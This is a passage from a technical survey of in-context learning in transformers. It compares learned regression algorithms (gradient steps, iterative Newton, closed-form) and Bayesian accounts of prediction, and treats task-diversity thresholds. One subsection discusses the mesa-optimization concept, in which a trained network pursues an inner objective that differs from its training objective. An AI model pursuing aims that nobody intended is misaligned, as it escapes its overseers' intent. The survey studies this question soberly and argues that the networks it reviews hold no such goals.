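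On noiseless data, the network was closest to least squares by both measures, and the squared difference was below 0.01 for almost any number of demonstrations. With fewer than 8 demonstrations, many rules fit perfectly. In two dimensions, for example, the coefficients (1, 1) and (2, 0) both fit the single demonstration $x = (1, 1)$, $y = 2$, but they predict 1 and 2 for the query (1, 0). Least squares conventionally takes the smallest coefficients, here (1, 1), and the network's answers consistently followed the same convention. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that it learned this convention because its training coefficients came from a bell curve centred on zero.

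Results from training on noisy data supported this explanation. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the coefficients have variance $\tau^2$, ridge regression has the smallest average error when its penalty is $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. At every noise level tested, this was the ridge penalty that best described the network.

The algorithm a network matched best also depended on its depth. On noiseless problems, a one-layer network was closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. Ridge regression is not the best method without noise, so the two- to four-layer networks seem to have been limited by their size.

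So far, the evidence that the networks behave like ridge regression concerns only their answers, and it doesn't show that they run either of the two constructions. A 16-layer network has too few layers to process 40 demonstrations one at a time with the Sherman–Morrison formula. Networks using vectors of length 16 also gave ridge-like answers to 8-dimensional problems, although the Sherman–Morrison construction would need to store a matrix of 64 numbers.

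### Too fast for gradient descent

If each layer takes one gradient step, a 12-layer network takes at most 12. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that this is far too few to explain the accuracy of trained networks. They used the same architecture and the same 20-dimensional problems as Garg and colleagues. After training, they froze the network and fitted a new output layer after each existing layer to get a prediction from every depth. For each prediction, they looked for the number of steps of a given algorithm that produced errors most similar to the network's.

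Their main candidate was iterative Newton, which improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = X^\top X$ by

$$M \leftarrow 2M - MSM$$

and then uses $MX^\top y$ as the coefficients. Methods like this are called second-order because they use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 5), $S$ is 5 and the least squares slope is 2.4. If $M$ starts at 0.1, the slopes are:

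| Newton updates | Slope | Gradient steps to the same slope (step size 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.39 | 8 |

Each Newton update squares the remaining relative error, which here has the same effect as doubling the number of gradient steps, so ten updates would reduce the error about as much as a thousand gradient steps.

In the trained transformer, each layer from the third to the ninth made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match these layers, and hundreds of steps to match some single layers.

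Fu and colleagues made the problem harder by giving half the input directions a variance of 100 and the other half a variance of 1. Gradient descent now needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still performed like 21 Newton iterations. The directions changed from prompt to prompt, so a preconditioner stored in the weights could not have corrected for them. If $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $S$, gradient descent needs on the order of $\kappa \log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, while iterative Newton needs only about $\log \kappa + \log\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

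The paper also proves that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k + 8$ layers. With this construction, 21 iterations would take 29 layers, so a 12-layer network must be using something more compact. BFGS, which estimates the curvature from successive gradients, matched the layers about as well as Newton's method did. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the network approximates some second-order method.

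That rules out plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but not every method that takes gradient steps. After $k$ steps, the highest power of $S$ is roughly $k$ for gradient descent and roughly $2^k$ for Newton's method. The GD++ correction in the previous section is cubic in each eigenvalue, so the highest power triples at every layer and also grows exponentially with depth. Fu and colleagues mention in a footnote that later work found a variant of gradient descent with second-order speed. Whether to call such a method gradient descent or Newton's method is partly a matter of taste.

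The algorithm a transformer learns also depends on the operations available to it. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, built a two-layer network of linear attention and layer normalization for one-dimensional inputs. With such inputs, least squares needs only one division, of the covariance of $x$ and $y$ by the variance of $x$. Linear attention can't divide, but layer normalization divides a vector by the spread of its entries. If the attention layer writes the variance into some of those entries and makes the others tiny, layer normalization performs the needed division. Hagiwara reports that, after training, a network of this type mainly used the closed-form solution rather than gradient steps. The training target was the least squares answer itself, and a penalty kept the number of active weights low, so other training conditions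 might produce a different algorithm.

### Why the answers cannot settle it

With enough noiseless demonstrations, any sound regression method finds the true rule, so agreement on those prompts is no evidence of how the network works. Shorter prompts distinguish methods better, but gradient descent from zero, iterative Newton and the closed-form method all end at the same solution, the one with the smallest coefficients. A match to ridge regression doesn't identify the algorithm either. In the example above, three gradient steps and ridge regression with a penalty of about 0.71 both give a slope of 2.1.

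Predictions from successive layers add information about speed. But gradient descent and Newton's method pass through the same slopes in the table and differ only in how quickly they do so, and nobody knows in advance how many steps a trained layer can perform. Also, fitting a new output layer at each depth finds the best prediction that a linear readout can extract from the activations, which later layers may never use.

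Unfamiliar prompts can distinguish methods that give the same answers on familiar ones. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), a 12-layer transformer trained on problems with 20 demonstrations and 5 coefficients did poorly when the answers came from a new distribution, while gradient descent was much less affected. This is stronger evidence against gradient descent as the transformer's algorithm than a failure on rescaled inputs would be. Rescaling can also make gradient descent with a fixed step size fail, whereas this test left the eigenvalues that govern gradient descent unchanged.

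Garg and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. For fixed inputs, least squares, Newton and gradient descent from zero all give answers proportional to the $y$ values. If the network used one of these algorithms, tripling the coefficients would multiply its squared error by at most nine, from 0.0006 to about 0.005. The error rose to 0.028, so the network cannot have been running any of them exactly.

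According to *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), transformers can do well on their training distribution and fail in settings where classical estimators generalise exactly. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a 2024 study of adversarial attacks, which are small changes made to a prompt to cause an error. The attacks transferred poorly between transformers trained from different random starts, and between transformers and classical algorithms. If two networks ran the same algorithm, most attacks on one should work on the other.

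A transformer trained on regression could learn a procedure that works only near its training inputs. This would explain why, in a study cited by *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), transformers trained on least squares failed on shifted prompts and their behaviour reflected the eigenvalues of the training data. It would also explain why Garg and colleagues' network was far more accurate than it could have been by using the best set of coefficients from its training. *The Illusion of Replacement* calls the first result consistent with memorisation rather than running an algorithm, but the second is evidence against memorisation if that means storing answers.

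Evidence from inside the network helps, but its strength depends on the method. Akyürek and colleagues trained probes, which are small networks that predict a chosen quantity from the transformer's activations. On 4-dimensional problems, a probe could recover the vector $X^\top y$ from about layer 7 and the least squares coefficients from about layer 12. We would expect this order if the network first adds up products and then solves for the coefficients. A two-layer probe did better than a linear one, so the network does not store these quantities as plainly as the constructions do. The probes' success did not come only from their own computation, because they recovered $X^\top y$ much less well from a network trained on one fixed set of coefficients, which had nothing to learn from its prompts.

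Gradient descent, Newton and ridge regression all use $X^\top y$, so recovering it with a probe doesn't favour any of them over the others. A probe also doesn't show whether the network uses the quantity it recovers. To test that, an experimenter has to intervene, for example by overwriting the coefficients at layer 12 with those of another task and checking whether the answers change to match. If the network runs a specific algorithm, each change should have a predictable effect, and a different effect would count against that algorithm.

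### A solver learned from next-token prediction

All these networks were trained on prompts laid out as regression problems. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, which is closer to language modelling. The items were vectors $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, and in the simplest case each sequence had its own hidden matrix that turned each vector into the next. To predict well, a network has to estimate the matrix from the sequence so far, which is a regression problem with the pairs $(s_1, s_2)$, $(s_2, s_3)$ and so on as its demonstrations.

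A stack of gradient steps works badly here because early positions cannot receive information from later ones. von Oswald and colleagues describe an alternative based on the ridge prediction:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \Big(\sum_{i<t} s_{i+1}s_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i<t} s_i s_i^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\Big)^{-1} s_t$$

A series of attention layers can gradually approximate the inverse multiplied by $s_t$. One gradient step from zero then supplies the sum on the left. With enough layers, the result approaches the exact ridge solution.

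The evidence is strongest for linear-attention networks that received neighbouring vectors already paired. A trained single layer carried out one gradient step almost exactly. For a six-layer network, the researchers found a formula that needed 16 parameters per attention head in each layer instead of 3,200. Blending the formula's weights with the trained ones barely reduced accuracy. The researchers admit that the formula is hard to interpret, so they also used probes. The probes recovered both the next vector and the inverse multiplied by $s_t$ more accurately with depth.

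Standard transformers with softmax gave similar probe results. Their first layer learned to copy the previous vector into the current position, which forms the pairs. The researchers also trained a linear attention layer to imitate one softmax layer, then replaced that layer with it. From the second layer on, the swap barely changed the loss if the vectors had enough dimensions. It didn't work for the first layer, as one would expect if that layer does the copying. The swap shows that the later layers don't depend on softmax, which the researchers' proposed solver doesn't need either, but it doesn't test the inverse directly.

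Their most revealing result is arguably a mistake the networks made, because many learners improve with more examples but few would make this particular mistake. After this training, they gave the networks ordinary regression prompts, with inputs and answers alternating. The prediction error fell with more demonstrations, but not as far as it should have. The first layer still paired every item with its successor, so the network treated the meaningless $y_1 \to x_2$ as an example along with $x_1 \to y_1$. Least squares applied to the same pairs had a similar error curve, including a brief rise at the start.

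Training has been proved to find such a solver only in a much simpler case. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, analyse one linear attention layer trained on sequences in which each coordinate is multiplied at every step by its own fixed complex number of size 1. They also assume diagonal starting weights and infinitely small training steps. If certain averages of products of the first vector's coordinates are zero, as they are when the coordinates are independent with mean zero, training produces a layer that performs exactly one step of gradient descent from zero. They do not show that this condition is necessary. But they prove that when every sequence starts with a vector of ones, which violates the condition, training does not in general lead to plain gradient descent. Their simulations suggest that it leads to a preconditioned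 version.

A layer that learns a gradient step does not always predict well, either. If the first vector's coordinates come from a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, the layer's prediction averages only one fifth of the true value, even for very long sequences. The cause is again that the step size is stored in the weights. A coordinate that starts at $x$ keeps the size $|x|$ throughout the sequence, so its correct step size is $1/x^2$, which varies between sequences. Squared error gives the most weight to large values of $x$, which need small steps, so training settles on $1/(5\sigma^2)$. If each first vector has a single non-zero coordinate of fixed size $c$, the correct step size is always $1/c^2$, and the layer can learn to predict the sequence. Zheng and colleagues expect more complex networks to overcome this limitation, but their theorem does not cover the multi-layer solver.

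### An inner learner is not an inner goal

The word "mesa-optimization" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019). Training is a search for weights that score well on a loss. If this search produces a network that itself searches for something, according to an objective represented inside it, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer. They worried that its objective could differ from the training objective, so that a capable system might pursue aims nobody intended.

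von Oswald and colleagues borrow the term to stress that training produced the optimisation process and that nobody built it into the architecture. In their networks, the process adjusts the coefficients of a temporary linear rule, and the objective is the rule's squared error on vectors already in the input. The result is a prediction. Nothing in this process compares possible actions or prefers one state of the world to another. The network also has no way to make its regression error smaller by changing what comes next in the sequence, since the data are fixed before it runs.

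Even the narrow term may not apply, depending on the algorithm. Gradient descent and Newton's method improve a candidate rule step by step, so it is reasonable to call them searches. A network like Hagiwara's divides a covariance by a variance, which gives the rule that minimises the squared error without trying any others. Since both kinds of network can give the same answers, good regression performance alone does not show that a network contains an optimizer.

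A small version of the mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues describe occurs in these experiments. The network that learned to pair every item with its successor kept doing so on regression prompts, where half of the pairs were meaningless. Its inner objective suited its training but not the new task. This only made its predictions worse, because the objective governs nothing else.

An inner learner could still be part of a system with goals, since choosing actions well usually requires predicting their results. To show that a network has such a goal, one would also have to find that it represents possible actions and ranks their predicted outcomes, and that this ranking affects what it does.

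## Is in-context learning Bayesian inference over tasks?

On noisy regression problems, Akyürek and colleagues' networks gave nearly the same answers as ridge regression with the penalty that suits the noise, which is the Bayesian estimate. Many researchers think that in general, a model learning in context weights the tasks from its training by how well each one fits the demonstrations, then averages the answers those tasks would give. This is true almost by definition for a perfectly trained model, so the useful evidence is about how real models depart from it.

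### The posterior predictive

Let $D$ be the prompt, including the query's input, let $y$ be the next answer, and let $z$ be the unknown task. The Bayesian forecast, or posterior predictive, is

$$p(y \mid D) = \sum_z p(y \mid D, z)\, p(z \mid D), \qquad p(z \mid D) \propto p(D \mid z)\, p(z)$$

Here $p(z)$ is the prior over tasks, and $p(z \mid D)$ is the posterior, the probability of each task given the prompt.

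Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, both equally likely at first, and three throws give heads, heads, tails. The probability of this sequence is $0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.032$ if the coin's probability of heads is 0.2, and $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.128$ if it is 0.8. The posterior probabilities of these two cases are therefore 0.2 and 0.8, and the predicted probability of heads on the next throw is $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.68$. Reordering the throws only reorders the factors, so the prediction stays the same.

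Each heads multiplies the odds on the 0.8 coin by four, and each tails divides them by four. After eight heads in ten throws, the odds are $4^6$, or 4,096 to 1. The forecast is then almost exactly 0.8, so with enough data, averaging over tasks gives nearly the same forecast as picking the most likely task.

### Why perfect training makes a model Bayesian

A training program could repeatedly draw a task from $p(z)$, then draw a prompt $D$ and an answer $y$ from that task. The model assigns the answer a probability $q(y \mid D)$, and its loss is $-\log q(y \mid D)$, called log loss, which is the usual training loss for language models.

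Now take all the draws that happen to produce one particular prompt $D$. Among them, the next answer is $y$ with frequency $p(y \mid D)$, so the average loss on that prompt is

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid D)\log q(y \mid D) = -\sum_y p(y \mid D)\log p(y \mid D) + \sum_y p(y \mid D)\log \frac{p(y \mid D)}{q(y \mid D)}$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if $q$ equals $p$. The model with the lowest loss must therefore forecast $p(y \mid D)$, which is the posterior predictive. In the coin example, a model that settles on the likelier coin and forecasts 0.8 loses an average of 0.058 bits more than one that forecasts 0.68. (Bits are the unit of log loss when the logarithm has base 2.)

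This proof does not depend on the transformer architecture and would apply equally to an enormous lookup table. Designers of prior-fitted networks for tabular data deliberately rely on it when they train on data from a prior they choose. The proof gives no guarantee for prompts that the training distribution never produces.

For language models, it is also unclear what $z$ is, because web text was not generated by drawing from a list of tasks. If $z$ stood for the entire document, any language model would be trivially Bayesian. To make the claim falsifiable, one has to specify the tasks or test a property that every sensible choice of tasks implies.

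### Documents with hidden concepts

Xie and colleagues treat the tasks as hidden concepts. In their model of training text, each document has a concept, such as "short biography", that determines the order in which information tends to appear. A biography might go from name to nationality to occupation. Formally, each concept is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random from token to token, with probabilities set by the concept, and each state emits a token. To predict the text well, a language model has to infer the concept from the preceding text.

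The model can then use the same ability on a prompt that pairs names with nationalities. But such a prompt is unlikely to occur as a document, because real biographies seldom jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". These jumps are also evidence, and they could lead the model to infer the wrong concept.

The main theorem gives a condition under which they don't matter in the end. Let $z^*$ be the prompt's concept and $z$ a competing one, and let each example have $k$ tokens. The condition is

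$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(z^* \,\|\, z) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side measures how well the tokens inside an example distinguish the two concepts. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from each example's starting point and the delimiter before it. If the inequality holds for every competing concept, each competitor's weight shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, as in the coin case. The model's most likely answer then becomes the best possible one. When some competitors are too similar to rule out, Xie and colleagues prove under further assumptions that the remaining excess error falls roughly as $1/k$. Longer examples help even if the extra tokens are all in the inputs.

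The theorem assumes that the prompt's concept was among those in training and that the model has learned the training distribution exactly. It is therefore a result about a distribution of text, and experiments are needed to show whether trained networks behave the same way. To test this, Xie and colleagues made a synthetic data set, GINC, with 1,000 documents from five concepts, about 10 million tokens. They trained transformers on it, as well as LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention. Both improved when the prompt had more examples and when the examples were longer. Transformers trained on a single concept or on random transitions did not improve with more examples.

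A 4-layer transformer also failed on concepts absent from its training, as expected if the prior gives them no weight. The test is weak, though, because the same kind of network was only 60% accurate on familiar concepts with a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of length 10, compared with 85% for a 16-layer transformer and 96% for the LSTM. Reordering the same four examples also changed its accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Exact inference could also depend somewhat on order, because each token in a GINC document depends on earlier ones. But the 4-layer network fitted its training data noticeably worse than the others, so imperfect training probably explains part of the variation.

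### The shape of the learning curve

If in-context learning is Bayesian, one should be able to predict how quickly it improves. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024), the probability of a correct answer after $n$ examples is

$$p_n = \frac{\rho_+ P_+^{Kn+1} + \rho_- P_-^{Kn+1}}{\rho_+ P_+^{Kn} + \rho_- P_-^{Kn}}$$

Here $\rho_+$ is the prior probability of the right task, and $P_+$ is the probability of each example under that task. The symbols with a minus are for the competing tasks, and $K$ sets how much evidence one example provides. For the two coins with $K = 1$, the formula gives 0.5, 0.68, 0.76 and 0.79 over a run of heads, and the values then level off at 0.8.

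On GINC, Arora and colleagues fitted this law and three non-Bayesian curves to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian law had the smallest error, 0.049 as a fraction of the average value, followed by a power law at 0.062. The fitted priors were also roughly uniform, like the real mixture of concepts. But when they fitted the curves to all the data, the four were about equally accurate. On seven language models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the errors were again close, from 0.160 for a logistic curve to 0.168 for the power law, with the Bayesian law at 0.163. Arora and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning, but do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

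### A test of coherence

A sharper test doesn't require guessing about the tasks. If the order of a set of observations carries no information, a Bayesian model should give every ordering the same probability, a property called exchangeability. Conversely, de Finetti's theorem implies that, under mild conditions, any model that treats an infinite sequence of observations as exchangeable makes the same predictions as some Bayesian model.

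Exchangeability implies the martingale property, which is easier to check. A model's forecast should not change, on average, when the model generates extra observations and adds them to its data. After heads, heads, tails, the forecast of heads is 0.68. If a generated fourth throw is heads, which has probability 0.68, the next forecast rises to 0.765. If it is tails, the forecast falls to 0.5. The average is $0.68 \times 0.765 + 0.32 \times 0.5 = 0.68$, as before. If the average forecast drifts, the model is learning from data it generated itself.

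Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give a practical example of why exchangeability matters. A company halfway through a drug trial might use a language model to fill in the remaining patients' data and decide whether to stop early. Without exchangeability, the prediction could depend on whose data the model fills in first.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 (7B), Mistral (7B), two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model observations from a known source and had it continue the series many times. They then checked whether the average drifted and whether successive values were related as Bayesian inference predicts, and compared the results with the range for a Bayesian reference model.

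| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range; GPT-4 outside it for two of three coins |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Clear violations in every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80 | 40 | Violations in both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

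The series with 100 generated values are the least informative, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, it does so at least once in 22% of series of 25 and in 63% of series of 100. Falck and colleagues recognise this problem, so they kept most series short and removed outliers. The violations on bell-curve numbers and medical records are harder to dismiss because they occurred in short series.

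Falck and colleagues also measured how fast the models' uncertainty shrank as the number of observed coin flips grew. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly than in Bayesian inference, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral were closer to the Bayesian rate. They suggest that instruction tuning, the later training that makes a model follow requests, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coin flips. This is plausible because the proof above relies on log loss over the data, and instruction tuning changes the training objective.

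They conclude that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. This seems right for Bayesian models that treat the data as exchangeable, but other Bayesian models would also fail the test. Suppose that before each throw there is a one in ten chance that someone swaps the 0.2 coin for the 0.8 coin or the reverse. After one heads, correct inference gives a forecast of 0.644 for the second throw and 0.615 for the third, so the average forecast drifts. Many series in ordinary text do change over time, so it might be reasonable for a model trained on them to predict change. But after 50 or 100 steady observations, a good Bayesian model should give change a low probability, unless its prior strongly favored change.

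### Fading memory

Results from *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) are consistent with this view. Gupta, Corona and colleagues tested open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2 and the Pythia series, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Telling the models without instruction tuning that a coin was biased had little effect, and they still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%. Showing the models example flips changed their predictions much more, although even 100 flips did not remove the error completely.

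In one experiment the coin's probability of heads changed from 0.75 to 0.25 after 50 flips. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which counts all flips equally, did not match the models' forecasts. Gupta and colleagues got a much better match, almost perfect in some cases, by multiplying the old counts by a number $\gamma$ slightly below 1 at each flip:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + [\text{heads}], \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + [\text{tails}], \qquad \text{forecast} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

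The brackets equal 1 if the flip had that result and 0 otherwise. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, a flip from ten steps earlier would count about a third as much as a new one. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors and think the updates are broadly Bayesian. But they fitted $\gamma$ to each model, and a Bayesian account with an adjustable prior and memory can match the behavior of many learners.

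### Bayesian on average

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) reply differently in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that language models violate exchangeability and measure how much this adds to their log loss. When the data come from the Bayesian reference model, a predictor's extra loss over a sequence is the sum of its KL divergences from the Bayesian forecasts, as the earlier proof implies. This extra loss equals the error of the forecast averaged over all orderings of the data plus the additional loss from using a single ordering.

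For instance, if the right forecast is 0.68 and a model gives 0.58 for one ordering and 0.78 for another, the two forecasts average to the right value. But using just one of them still adds about 0.034 bits of expected log loss, on average, compared with the right forecast.

Chlon and colleagues found that after 256 binary observations, the forecasts of Qwen2.5-7B, mixed with 1% of a uniform forecast, had an extra loss of only 0.020 bits. For the 14B version, it was 0.011 bits. But nearly any sensible method gives the same forecast with that much data, so the results for short prompts are more informative. After one heads, a rule that predicts the observed frequency would give another heads a probability of 1. After four observations, the 7B model's forecast, averaged over orderings, was 0.011 bits from the Bayesian forecast and about 0.145 bits from the frequency rule's.

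This shows that the model makes sensibly cautious predictions when it has little data. It is weaker evidence for Bayesian inference specifically, since many simple rules for making cautious predictions match a Bayesian forecast for some prior. For example, adding one to the count of each outcome before computing frequencies gives the exact Bayesian forecast for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The model's predictions were about as close to that rule's predictions as to the reference.

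Averaging can also make any model look better, Bayesian or not, because the log loss of an average forecast is never higher than the average log loss of the separate forecasts. A company that fills in its missing patients in one order gets a single forecast, so it benefits from averaging only if it runs the model on several orderings. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, averaging over 16 orderings improved Qwen2.5-7B's log loss only slightly and had no clear effect on its accuracy. Order sensitivity can therefore violate Bayesian inference and still matter little in practice.

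Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on coin flips, where an exact Bayesian reference is available. They varied how the networks received information about position. Networks without this information made forecasts that did not depend on order, as their design guaranteed, and order had a tiny effect on the others. Over sequences of 200 flips, the extra loss averaged across orderings was about 0.002 bits per flip for every design, and it was 0.005 to 0.010 for the worst orderings they sampled. Transformers trained directly on the task therefore come very close to the posterior predictive.

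### Tests from 2026

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model received 100 coin flips, one per conversation turn, and forecast the next flip each time. The researchers compared these forecasts with the add-one rule, their Bayesian reference for the probability of heads. All the models' forecasts usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the coins more clearly. But larger models were not simply closer to Bayesian updating, because their forecasts frequently went too far towards 0 or 1, while those of smaller models often stayed too close to one half.

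Another of their tasks separates the two factors in the posterior predictive. A model reads a user's film ratings, infers which of four types the user belongs to, and predicts the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. Some gap between the models' predictions and the Bayesian reference was inevitable, because the models received only average ratings for each type while the reference used the full distributions. Still, Samanta and colleagues found a similar gap when models inferred a patient's style of communication and then judged the urgency of the symptoms. A model can apparently get $p(z \mid D)$ roughly right and fail to use it in the sum.

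*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answered the same question repeatedly, with their earlier answers left in the prompt. The average forecast drifted for about five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues interpret the settled forecast as the model's coherent belief.

The accuracy figures for Llama make that reading doubtful. On a test of common-sense questions, its settled forecasts were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when it answered directly. Accuracy returned to 78% when the prompt began with five answers the model had given separately. A model could also settle just by repeating itself. These prompts also contain no demonstrations of a task to learn, so the results are better evidence about coherence than about in-context learning.

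The newest language model in these experiments is OLMo-3-7B, from 2025. None of the experiments includes a frontier model from 2025 or 2026, so it is still unknown how closely such models follow Bayesian updating.

### What the network computes and how

The Bayesian account describes which prediction a network makes for each prompt. Gradient descent, Newton's method and the closed-form solution are accounts of how the network computes that prediction, so the Bayesian account and one of these can both be true of the same network.

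The two-coin problem has at least two solutions. One can store a probability for each coin and update it after every throw. Or one can count heads and tails, take the difference $d$, and calculate

$$0.2 + \frac{0.6}{1 + 4^{-d}}$$

For heads, heads, tails, $d$ is 1 and the result is 0.68. The second method gives exactly Bayesian answers without ever storing a probability for either coin. It would also suit a transformer, because attention can do the counting and an MLP can apply the formula.

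There is some evidence that a language model counts outcomes. Chlon and colleagues used a linear probe to read the number of positive outcomes and the length of the sequence almost perfectly from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. They then copied a small part of the activations from one prompt into another with different counts. This restored more than 85% of the difference in the model's forecasts, whereas copying random parts of the same size had no such effect. The model therefore appears to use the counts to compute its forecast, but this doesn't show that the forecast is Bayesian, because the frequency rule needs the same counts.

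Regression gives a clearer example of the two accounts working together. With a suitable penalty, ridge regression gives the Bayesian prediction, and a deep network can approach it with an iterative method. Training pushes Mahankali and colleagues' single attention layer towards the same prediction, but the layer can take only one gradient step. The Bayesian account explains what training favours, while the algorithmic account explains what the layer ends up computing. The layer's answers are not Bayesian, so the two accounts imply different predictions when the architecture cannot compute the Bayesian one.

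The Bayesian account is compatible with both task recognition and task learning. If there are only two possible coins, inference amounts to recognising which one is in use, but with a continuous range of regression coefficients, the same formula produces a rule that may never have occurred in training. How much a Bayesian learner can learn from its prompt therefore depends on the range of tasks in its prior, and it cannot learn a task to which the prior assigns zero probability, however many demonstrations the prompt contains.

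## When can a trained network learn a task that was not in its training data?

Small transformers trained on a fixed list of tasks can learn other tasks of the same kind if the list is long enough, but they fail on them if it is short. They can learn new tasks even though a network with the lowest possible training loss would stick to the list and fail on everything else. For example, if training includes only two regression slopes, 1 and 3, a network's training loss is lowest when it always answers with a mixture of the two, even if the prompt plainly shows a slope of 5.

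### Two predictors for a fixed list of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression with 8-dimensional inputs and up to 16 demonstrations. Before training, they drew $M$ coefficient vectors from a standard normal distribution, one for each task. Each training prompt used one of these vectors, picked at random, with new inputs and new noise of variance 0.25. They could therefore train the network on more prompts without adding tasks.

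They compared the network with two predictors. Both compute a posterior predictive, but from different priors. The memorising predictor assumes that the task is one of the $M$ training vectors $w_i$, and averages them according to how well each fits the demonstrations:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_i = \sum_j (y_j - w_i^\top x_j)^2$$

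where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The generalising predictor assumes only that the task came from the bell curve. It is ridge regression with a penalty of $\sigma^2$.

Suppose the training slopes are 1 and 3, and the prompt contains four demonstrations, each (1, 5). The squared errors add up to 64 for slope 1 and 16 for slope 3. With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the weights are proportional to $e^{-128}$ and $e^{-32}$, so the memorising predictor gives slope 3 almost all the weight and predicts 3 for the query 1. Ridge regression predicts $20/(4 + 0.25)$, or about 4.7.

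| Demonstrations | Memorising predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) once | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| (1, 5) four times | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| (1, 5) sixteen times | 3.0 | 4.9 |

The first row shows why training should favour memorising. If the slope is 3, the memorising predictor gets it right from a single demonstration, while ridge regression still shrinks its estimate towards zero. Every training prompt comes from a listed task, so no predictor has a lower average training loss than the memorising one. A network that answers 4.7 in the second row therefore has a higher training loss than the memorising predictor.

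### The task-diversity threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, an eight-layer transformer closely matched the memorising predictor, doing well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew further, its error on new tasks fell much faster than the memorising predictor's and approached that of ridge regression.

One possible explanation is that the network had not trained long enough to memorise the longer lists of tasks. Raventós and colleagues had kept the total number of prompts fixed, so a longer list meant fewer prompts per task. They tested this explanation by doubling and then quadrupling the number of prompts with the same tasks. If too little training were the cause, the extra prompts should have moved the network towards memorising at every list length.

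With lists of 1,024 to $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks, the extra prompts moved the network away from ridge regression. From $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks onwards, they moved it closer to ridge regression, even on the training tasks, where memorising would have helped. Individual tasks were not rare, since even at the smallest number of prompts the network had seen each of 16,384 tasks about 7,800 times. Raventós and colleagues place the threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks and expect the change to become perfectly sharp with unlimited prompts.

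A network might also store its training tasks only approximately, which would spread its prior to nearby tasks and help with new ones. To test this, the researchers blurred the memorising predictor by replacing each stored vector with a small bell curve. The transformer still outperformed the blurred predictor, even though they chose the curves' width to give that predictor its best results on new tasks.

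The threshold depends on the network and on how it is trained:

- Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, lowered the threshold. It also made the predictions worse.
- For a smaller, four-layer network, the threshold was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. Adding layers or lengthening its vectors raised it. Lengthening the vectors of the eight-layer network made no difference.
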